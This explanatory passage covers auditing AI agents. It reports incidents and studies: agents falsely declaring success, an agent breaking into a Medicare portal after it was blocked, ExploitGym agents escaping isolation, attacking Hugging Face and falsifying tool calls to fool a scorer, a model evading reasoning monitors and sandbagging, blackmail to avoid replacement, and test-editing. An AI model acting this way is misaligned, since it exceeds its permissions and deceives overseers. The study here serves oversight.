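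In one example, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap at 2 p.m. The agent has to find out which has priority, mark the other as rescheduled in its title, and post a summary in a particular Slack channel. It must not mark the one with priority as rescheduled or change the titles of three other Zoom meetings and another calendar event, and nothing may appear in the general Slack channel.

The designers expected these mistakes. The same calendar has a 9 a.m. team meeting that none of the listed checks covers, so an agent could delete it and still pass. The checks on the three Zoom meetings cover only their titles, so an agent could also move one to another day and still pass. A stricter method is to list the permitted changes and count every other difference as a fault, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does with its set of authorised writes. That would catch the deleted meeting, but whoever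 writes the list has to think of every harmless difference, such as an updated timestamp.

Even a complete comparison of the final state with the starting state can't show how the agent got there. Shepard and Salimans accept this limit deliberately, so an agent that updates a record five times gets the same score as one that updates it once. But they also show why an auditor should check the state instead of relying on the agent's summary. Claude Opus had declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT 5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

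On a live server, other people and programs keep working while the agent does. Giving the agent its own account helps separate its changes from everyone else's in the server's logs. Bechard and colleagues recommend accounts with restricted permissions, though mainly to limit the damage an agent can do. Even when the agent has its own account, if it starts another program, that program's changes may appear under a different name.

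### Auditing requests

Since their checking programs could miss unrequested changes, Bechard and colleagues also examined every request in the traces that could have changed something. They covered 2,911 runs by terminal agents, which write their own commands, and 2,914 by tool-use agents, which choose from a fixed catalog of tools. The runs came from 729 tasks and four language models.

Some tasks asked only for information, so any attempt to change data was unrequested. The terminal agents tried to change data in 9 of 465 runs of these tasks (1.9%) and the tool-use agents in 2 of 466 (0.4%), counting each model's attempt at a task as a separate run. In the clearest case, the task was to read the token for an RSS feed on GitLab, but with three of the four models, the agent tried to replace the token with a new one.

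The terminal agents created duplicate records on 2 of 200 tasks that each required a single new record, while the tool-use agents created no duplicates. One of the duplicates still counted as a success because the checking program tested only for the existence of a matching record.

These figures suggest that unrequested writes were rare, at least on short, single-platform tasks. They are weaker evidence about tasks where the agent was supposed to change something, since an unrequested write is harder to recognize among requested ones. Bechard and colleagues expect side effects to matter more on harder tasks.

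They call their work an audit of requests because it covers what each agent issued and what the platform returned, not the platform's final state. Terminal agents attempted 3.30 writes per task and tool-use agents 1.23, but the platforms rejected 31% of the terminal agents' attempts and only 2% of the tool-use agents' attempts. Much of the difference came from retries. Terminal agents sent at least two writes to the same address on 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 20.2% for tool-use agents. Counting requests as changes would greatly exaggerate how much the terminal agents had altered.

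Leaving out refused requests doesn't entirely solve the problem. ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user. When a terminal agent requested this, the server returned a success code, but nothing happened, because the feature depends on browser cookies.

A request can also do more than it appears to. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, tool-use agents had no tool for reaching the data they needed, so they created scripts that ran on the server with the agents' privileges. A list of tool calls would show only that an agent created a script. Some business platforms also have rules that make one write trigger others, and those further changes may not appear in any request.

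Bechard and colleagues didn't attempt the audit for agents that work through a web browser. In such an agent's trace, a click that submits a form looks the same as a click that opens a menu, so an auditor has to rely much more on the state of the system.

### What the record has to contain

A request audit is only as good as the record behind it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that a sound audit has five conditions, and they describe how each can fail:

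1. **Action recoverability.** The record has to show what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it. This fails if a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back.
2. **Lifecycle coverage.** The record has to include the surrounding steps, such as retries and approvals. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent was getting around the policy.
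3. **Policy checkability.** The record has to contain whatever we need to decide if the agent followed the rules. If a tool requires the user's approval and the log has no field for approvals, we can't decide whether the agent complied.
4. **Responsibility attribution.** The auditor has to be able to trace an action back to whoever started it. This fails if one agent delegates a task to another, which uses a third party's software to fetch sensitive data, and the log shows only the second agent's request.
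5. **Evidence integrity.** The record has to be protected against undetected changes. An ordinary database table fails this condition if someone can edit it afterwards without leaving a sign.

The third condition has a simple formal version. Applied to a record $\mathcal{L}$, a rule $\pi$ has three possible verdicts:

$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) \in \{\text{comply},\ \text{violate},\ \bot\}$$

The symbol $\bot$ means that the record isn't enough to decide the question. Nian and colleagues prove that the verdict is always $\bot$ when a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant step. Logging more events that also lack the field doesn't help. Before the agent starts work, a company therefore has to decide which questions it will want to answer, because nobody can recover a field that the system never captured.

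Better records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, in which the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. Aegis stores the tool's name, inputs and output, the time, and the decision to allow or block the call, then signs the record. It identifies the component that made the call, but not the whole chain of delegation behind it.

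Nian and colleagues say that all five conditions are necessary, which is true for the kind of verdict they want, one that includes whether the agent broke a rule and who was responsible. Someone who wants to know only what changed could do without the third condition, but would need a record of the affected objects' state, which isn't among the five. Even a complete and signed record of an agent creating a script on a server might not show which files the script later deleted. For calls that can change something, the record should therefore include the relevant state before and after the call.

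### Running the session again

Snapshots and requests may show that the agent deleted the cache and that the reports stopped soon afterwards, but not whether the reports would have continued without the deletion. To check, an auditor could restore a copy of the server and rerun the session without the delete command.

One way to do this is to replay the recorded commands without the deletion, as Kovalenko and Redchych did in their simulation. This keeps everything else the same, but the later commands may no longer make sense. An agent that was still short of space would have looked for something else to delete. The other way is to block the deletion and let the agent decide what to do next. But the agent may then behave differently for reasons unrelated to the deletion, because language models usually choose their output partly at random.

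Bechard and colleagues say that running an agent again reproduces "a distribution of trajectories rather than any specific one". They ran all 330 ServiceNow tasks three times with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the standard deviation of the success rate was between 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points, depending on the type of agent. This average can be stable even if the results of individual tasks vary. The environment may also behave differently on a second run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that their restored copies failed at different moments from the original.

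The obvious remedy is to run the session many times with the action and many times without it. Suppose the reports fail in nine out of ten runs with the deletion and in one out of ten without it. This would be strong evidence that deleting the cache tends to stop the reports. It would also make the deletion the most likely explanation for that night's failure, though the failure could still have happened without it. Like the but-for test, reruns also miss a cause when a backup, such as the cleaner, would have had the same effect.

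### Comparing pairs of traces

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, compare two runs in much more detail. They wanted to know how an agent's work changes when it has a *skill*, a short document of instructions for a certain kind of job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 49 programming tasks twice, once with a relevant skill and once without. For each pair of traces, their method has four steps:

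1. It sorts the events into reading, writing, searching, running commands and thinking.
2. It divides each trace into phases, such as getting oriented, writing code and testing it.
3. It matches up the phases, and within them the steps where the agent's reasoning uses similar words. It then records a *divergence* wherever the matched actions differ in their target, content or outcome. A separate search finds files that the agent wrote with the skill but never touched without it.
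4. It labels divergences with patterns such as copying unsuitable text from the skill or adding content that the task didn't request.

The average share of software tests passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points with a skill, and didn't change on 45 of the 49 tasks. Yet the method found 696 divergences and applied 522 labels. The agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without a skill on 37 of the tasks, so the score had little room to rise there. Those tasks accounted for 415 of the 522 labels.

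The most relevant result for an auditor is that 112 of the divergences were writes to files that the agent touched only when it had the skill. Many of these files were settings, documentation or extra tests that nobody had requested. A test score wouldn't reveal these writes unless they broke something.

However, we can't conclude that the skills caused all 696 differences. Each task had one run per condition, and two runs without a skill would also have differed from each other. Nobody knows how many of the 696 are random. Every random difference between two traces adds to the count, whereas random differences in test scores tend to cancel out over many tasks. The search for extra files would also miss any that the agent wrote only when it had no skill. Zhou and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, not causal.

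The method is probably most useful for finding explanations to test. On one task, the share of tests passed fell from 100% without the skill to 80% with it. The skill ended with an instruction to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there, whereas without the skill it went on to check its code. None of the labels fit this case, but judging from the two traces, the instruction may have led the agent to stop before checking. Someone could test this by removing the instruction and running the task several more times.

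### Randomising during a run

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) use random assignment to separate effects from chance differences. In two of their experiments, each time an agent proposes a tool call, what is in effect a coin toss decides whether another language model reviews the call or it runs directly. The reviewer can approve the call, replace it or, in one of the two experiments, ask the customer for more information. The agent then continues, and its next proposal gets a new toss, so a single run provides several comparisons.

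The effect of a review at step $t$ is

$$b(h;\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_t(1;\pi) - Y_t(0;\pi) \mid H_t = h\big]$$

Here $h$ is everything recorded up to that point, including the proposed call. $Y_t(1;\pi)$ is the final outcome if the review takes place, $Y_t(0;\pi)$ is the outcome if it doesn't, and $\pi$ is the rule for later reviews. The rule matters because a review now may make little difference if a later one would catch the same mistake.

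In a simulated shop, reviews improved the success of an agent based on GPT-5 nano, both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The evidence was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. A third experiment measured harm instead. A programming agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash got up to six attempts at each problem, and after a failed attempt it randomly received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. Some of the estimates from the second and third experiments are:

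| Intervention | When | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, simulated phone | Any call about time or calculations | +1.8 points on the task score | −0.2 to 3.8 |
| Review, simulated phone | Constructing a timestamp | +6.9 points on the task score | 1.2 to 12.6 |
| Message encouraging test edits | After the first failed attempt | +3.3 percentage points in violations | 0.6 to 6.1 |
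| Message encouraging test edits | One attempt left | +9.4 percentage points in violations | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Message encouraging test edits | Fewer than half the tests passing | +0.3 percentage points in violations | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| Message encouraging test edits | At least 80% of the tests passing | +5.7 percentage points in violations | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The message seems to have been most harmful when the agent was close to finishing or running out of attempts, although the intervals for the first and last attempts overlap. The phone experiment covered 49 groups of calls, and its intervals are not adjusted for that many comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. Sawarni and colleagues therefore recommend separate trials to confirm promising results.

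To read these differences as effects, we have to make four assumptions:

- **Consistency.** What we observed is what would have happened under the assignments the run actually received. This becomes doubtful if "review" means a careful check in some runs and a glance in others.
- **Exchangeability.** Given the recorded history, the choice to intervene doesn't depend on how the run would have turned out. Tossing a coin ensures this. If engineers chose which calls to review, they might pick the ones that already looked likely to fail.
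- **Positivity.** Each option that we want to compare had some chance of being chosen. If a company reviews every deletion, its data can't show what happens without a review.
- **No interference.** An intervention in one run doesn't affect another run. This would fail if two agents shared a disk and one used up the space that the other needed.

These are enough to estimate the effect of a review when later reviews remain random. To estimate the effect of a single review with none afterwards, or of always reviewing a certain kind of call, Sawarni and colleagues also assume a mathematical form for how the effect varies with the agent's history. They checked this in the simulated shop by running each of nine review policies 456 times. For eight of the nine, the direct result fell within the interval they had estimated from the randomised data.

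These experiments measure the effect of reviewing a deletion, which differs from the effect of the deletion itself because the reviewer may approve it unchanged. To measure the deletion's effect, an auditor would have to block the deletion at random, preferably on a copy of the server.

Sawarni and colleagues' estimates are averages over many runs, so they can't show which decision contributed to a particular failure, although the researchers suggest they can. If a review rescues half the runs and ruins the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it determined the outcome of every run.

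## Finding out what an agent was aiming at

An auditor can observe an effect, such as a missing file, but has to infer the agent's aim. The evidence is usually the agent's instructions, its reasoning text, the order of its steps, what it did when a step failed, and what it does when someone changes the situation.

### Instructions and obstacles

Developers train AI agents to do what users ask, so if a user asked for 30 GB of free space, the agent was probably trying to free 30 GB. But the instruction is little evidence of how the agent meant to do that, since it could have followed the instruction by deleting almost anything.

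An auditor can also misjudge an agent's goal by relying on its instructions. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to fix a bug, and a program then runs tests to check the work. An agent trying to fix the bug and an agent trying to pass the tests will usually do the same things. Their actions will differ only if there is a way to pass the tests without fixing the bug. The auditor may also have only some of the instructions, because an agent can pick up others from web pages, files and other agents.

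An agent's behavior after a step fails is better evidence of whether it intended the step's result as a means to its goal. If it needed that result, it will usually try to get it another way, as Bratman's third test implies.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, and the site at first denied it some of the information. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* reports that the site blocked the agent's requests repeatedly, and that the agent tried other methods until it got in. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal,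 Says Report*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The government has found no evidence that it saw anyone's personal information.

According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI responded that its models "took actions we did not intend". That statement is about OpenAI's intentions rather than the agent's. Nobody had asked the agent to get around the site's restrictions, but that doesn't make doing so a side effect of its research. The agent was looking for data that the site wouldn't give it, so on the published facts, the break-in was most likely a means of getting that data.

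The files the agent wrote are harder to classify. If writing them helped it get in, they were also a means, but if they were only temporary copies, they were probably a side effect. TechRadar notes that neither the contents of these files nor the method of entry is public.

Persistence doesn't always show that an agent needed the thing it kept trying to get. Some programs retry every failed request automatically, and a model may try one method after another out of habit. Diario TI also reports that Transluce, a group that investigated similar activity, found three more episodes from May and June. In each, agents probed a site for weaknesses after failing to get information in the normal way. Transluce saw no evidence that any of these attempts to break in succeeded, and directly linked only two of the episodes to OpenAI's agents. In one of those two, after the main site blocked a download,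 the agent got the same public file from the developers' test server. This pattern makes it less likely that the Medicare agent got in by accident. We could be more confident that the break-in was a means of getting the data if we knew that the agent leaves the restrictions alone when the data is freely available.

### Reasoning text

An agent may state its aim outright in its reasoning text, often called its chain of thought. This text can also show what the agent foresaw, which is hard to find out any other way.

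A model's written reasoning can leave out considerations that influenced it and mention options it never seriously pursued, so an auditor should check whether the agent's later steps fit what it wrote. Some evidence suggests that stated choices predict actions, at least in simple settings. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) had a model choose between a harmful option and a refusal with a single-letter answer, and then act by calling a tool. They sometimes inserted the answer themselves to find out what follows each choice. After a harmful answer, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% after a refusal.

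Newer models may give auditors less evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less *monitorable* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehavior is harder to detect by reading its reasoning text. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

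OpenAI notes that its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. However, monitorability also fell in the company's standard evaluations, not just in tests of deliberate evasion. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes this finding from OpenAI's system card, the longer document about the model's safety tests.

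According to another passage from the system card, in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, merely telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning text disproportionately in one evaluation. This passage should worry auditors more, because a company that tells its agents about an audit may get less evidence from them. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% and Sol 16.1% on a measure of control over reasoning text, but these figures are second-hand.

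The trend may continue. Astra reportedly uses a *looped* design, in which the model runs the same layers several times and can do more of its work without writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring of reasoning text "has no good substitute now". OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning text.

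These findings mainly weaken inferences from what an agent's reasoning text leaves out. If the text doesn't mention the reports, that is now weaker evidence that the agent didn't think of them. But if the agent writes that it will stop the reports to free space and then stops them, that is still strong evidence of its aim, because a model has little reason to incriminate itself falsely.

### The order of steps

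An agent can leave things out of its reasoning text, but it normally has to take its steps in an order that works. If it compares the sizes of several folders, deletes the largest, checks the free space and stops, it was probably trying to free space. The order also limits what the agent can have known at each step. If it deleted the cache at 02:00 and first read a file at 02:10, that file isn't evidence that it foresaw an outage when it deleted the cache.

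An earlier step isn't always a means to a later one. Some agents tidy up before they start work, so an agent might delete a cache before it begins to look for space. The order of steps is most informative when the agent already had one of the things it might have been after, because it is then less likely to have been aiming at that thing. This kind of reasoning was important in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

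### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a *flag*, as proof. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

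Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, although stealing the answers is the more obvious explanation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

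The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 traces, including the agents' reasoning text, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. Most of the entries were fragments of some 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were separate messages. This was too much to read in six days, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the investigators checked selected parts themselves.

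Several findings count against the obvious explanation:

- **The agents already had the answers.** Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. They didn't think they could use it, because they believed that the scorer would also read their traces and reject a flag that they hadn't captured through the specified flaw.
- **Many thought there was no proper solution to steal.** An estimated 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw, and many of the agents were confident that theirs was one of these.
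- **The attack grew out of an effort to fool the scorer.** Agents had been working on this together for about two days before the attack. The agent that coordinated much of this work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no connection.
- **Most of them wrote about the scorer.** The investigators had an AI agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or in records of other runs in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive of about 60% and solutions or records to be the main motive of about 30%.

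The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI wasn't using one that read traces, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. An auditor who knew only how the scorer worked would have found the attack pointless, because it makes sense only given what the agents believed. The formal definitions of intention use the agent's own model of the world for the same reason.

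The first two findings are the most persuasive because they show why stolen answers would have been of little use to these agents. The counts are weaker evidence because the investigators didn't have time to inspect the classifications in detail. They also say the two main motives were often hard to separate, since a record of another agent's run might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. Some agents also joined for other reasons, with 25 of the 100 following an assignment from another agent or a division of labor, and 21 wanting to help the others. The conclusion is therefore well supported for the group but doesn't establish what any particular agent was aiming at.

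On either explanation, the break-in was a means. The agents also knew that it was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server, and others had ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but the agent never did.

#### Falsified records

In at least 96 of the traces, about 7%, the agents had falsified tool calls, so the trace didn't match what had happened. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. Their first search for deception had missed all the falsified calls.

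The agents' reasoning text shows that they did this to make it look to the scorer as if they had captured the flag properly. They rarely wrote about deceiving people. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their traces, but the investigators found no evidence that any planned to disguise their reasoning text, even though a scorer with the full trace could have read that too. In this incident, the reasoning text may therefore have been more trustworthy than the record of tool calls. We can't count on that with a model that has more control over its reasoning text, so an auditor should compare the trace with logs that the agent could not alter.

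#### Limits of the investigation

The investigators are most concerned about their reliance on AI agents for the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading, which may have made the agents' motives look better than they were. It was also one of the models under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have noticed any.

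The evidence had gaps too. The traces covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. They didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Such errors matter if the evidence for an agent's aim includes the order of two agents' steps. OpenAI could also redact the published report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

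The investigators also couldn't test what the agents were aiming at by changing the situation and seeing how they responded, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't query. For example, they couldn't tell a new group of agents exactly how the scorer worked and see whether those agents still attacked Hugging Face.

### Changing the situation

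OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. The model is given a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%.

To learn about aims from such a test, we would compare impossible tasks with similar ones that the model can solve. If the model attacks other systems only when its task is impossible, the attacks are probably a means of completing the task. If it attacks them equally often in both cases, it may have another aim. The result can mislead us if the model recognizes that it is in a test, or if its training included similar cases. The test also measures only what a model tends to do, so we can't infer from Sol's 48% why one agent attacked Hugging Face in July.

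Jaipersaud and Creager varied the situation more systematically. They studied *goal-harm conflicts*, in which a model must either do something harmful to protect a goal or refuse and lose the goal. Earlier researchers had found, for example, that a model might blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 such conflicts into a simulated mailbox and ran each version 1,880 times.

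| What the model had to do before it could choose the harm | Runs that ended in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to protect the goal | 45.3% |
| Infer from open messages which action would protect the goal | 25.4% |
| Find the messages with its tools, then make the same inference | 2.8% |

If the model acts harmfully in the first version, we have good reason to call the harm a means, since the model had read in the prompt what the harm would achieve. But this also meant that it didn't have to work out the plan itself. In the second version, a model that acts harmfully to protect its goal has worked out for itself that the harm is the way to do it. We are more likely to be wrong in calling the harm a means here, because the model might use the harmful tool without seeing the connection.

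The 2.8% is easy to misread as evidence that the model nearly always refuses. In fact, 84% of those runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{resolved}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{resolved})$$

A run is "resolved" if it ends in either the harmful action or a refusal. The model resolved 16% of the runs and chose the harmful action in 2.8% of all runs, so the second factor, the share of resolved runs that ended in harm, is about $0.028/0.16 \approx 0.18$. The model refused in only about 13% of all runs. These figures depend on another language model's classification of the runs. One of the researchers checked 30 of them and agreed with the classification on 25.

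An auditor can also change how important the goal is. If a model becomes more willing to do harm as the goal becomes more important, that suggests it does the harm for the sake of the goal. Jaipersaud and Creager found this pattern with short questions that paired 14 goals with 18 harms. They measured the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm separately, and the two together explained a little over half of the variation in the model's preferences on pairs they had held back.

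Auditors who describe a situation to an agent and ask what it would do may also underestimate how often it would choose harm. The model in this study chose the harm 47.8% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, but 73.8% of the time when it had to make a tool call in the same scenarios.

All these results come from one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the percentages may be very different for the agents that companies use now. Comparing versions is still useful, because if an auditor observes an agent only when it has to discover the harmful option, a low rate of harm may mean that the agent seldom finds that option.

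### The disk case, completed

The audit of the disk case needs a few more invented details. Before the deletion, the agent compared the sizes of several folders and wrote that the cache was the largest and that programs can rebuild their caches. Afterwards it checked the free space, reported that it had met the target, and stopped. Neither its reasoning text nor anything it had read mentioned the report service. The server's logs, which the agent couldn't alter, record which account made each change.

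The agent's listing of folders and its setting of a permission aren't in the table, because they changed nothing except perhaps some timestamps.

| Change | Cause | Baseline | End, means or side effect | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cache is gone | The agent's deletion | The server at 02:00 without the deletion | Means | The agent compared sizes and deleted the largest folder | High |
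| Free space rises from 5 GB to 31 GB | The agent's deletion | 5 GB, without the deletion | End (at least 30 GB) | The instruction; the agent checked the space and stopped | High |
| The reports fail for 40 minutes | The agent's deletion | The service running with its cache | Unforeseen side effect | The service's log lists missing cache files; the trace doesn't mention the service | High for the cause and that it wasn't intended, low that it was unforeseen |
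| The old logs are gone, which frees 8 GB | The scheduled job | The same night without the agent, when the job still runs | Neither, because it isn't the agent's effect | The job's script and log | High |
| New software fills the disk | The colleague's installation | The same night without the agent, with 13 GB free | Neither, because the colleague chose to install it | The colleague's account made the change | High for who did it, low for whether it would have fit in 13 GB |
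| The backup fails | The colleague's installation | The same night without the agent, when the backup presumably fails anyway | Neither, because it isn't the agent's effect | The backup's log and its space requirement | Moderate |

We can be fairly sure that the agent didn't intend the outage, because stopping the reports did nothing to free space and the agent never checked whether they had stopped. We are much less sure that it didn't foresee the outage, because that judgment depends on what is missing from the reasoning text. If the agent had read a configuration file that listed the cache as belonging to the report service, the auditor should change "unforeseen" to "foreseen", but with only moderate confidence, since the agent might have read the file without realizing what would follow.

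In a variant of this case, the agent stops the report service to free space. The service has the cache file open, so deleting the file frees nothing. The agent checks and finds that only 5 GB is free. It looks up which program is still using the file, finds the report service, and stops it. Free space rises to 31 GB, and the agent ends its session. An administrator restarts the service 40 minutes later.

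| Change | Cause | Baseline | End, means or side effect | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cache file is gone from its folder | The agent's deletion | The server without the deletion | Means | The agent deleted it and checked the space at once | High |
| The report service stops | The agent's stop command | The service running, with 5 GB free | Means | The deletion alone had failed to free space; the agent looked up what was using the file, then stopped it | High |
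| Free space rises from 5 GB to 31 GB | The deletion and the stop command together | 5 GB, without either one | End (at least 30 GB) | The instruction; the agent checked the space and stopped working | High |
| The service stays off for 40 minutes | The stop command, with nobody restarting the service sooner | The service restarted as soon as the space was free | Foreseen side effect | The agent knew that it had stopped the service and left it off | Moderate |

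Snapshots of the server at 01:00 and 03:00 could look the same in both versions of the case. Only the record of what happened in between shows that the agent stopped the service by accident in one version and as a means to an end in the other. In the variant, stopping the service was also something nobody had asked for, like the break-in at the Medicare portal.

The last row of the second table is the least certain. The agent needed the service to release the file, which takes only a moment, so its plan doesn't seem to have required a 40-minute outage. But if the agent expected the service to rebuild a 26 GB cache as soon as it restarted, leaving the service off until after the backup would also have been a means. An auditor could test this on copies of the server by varying whether the service rebuilds its cache and making sure the agent can find out whether it does. If the agent restarts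 the service only when that wouldn't fill the disk again, it probably left the service off to keep the disk space free.
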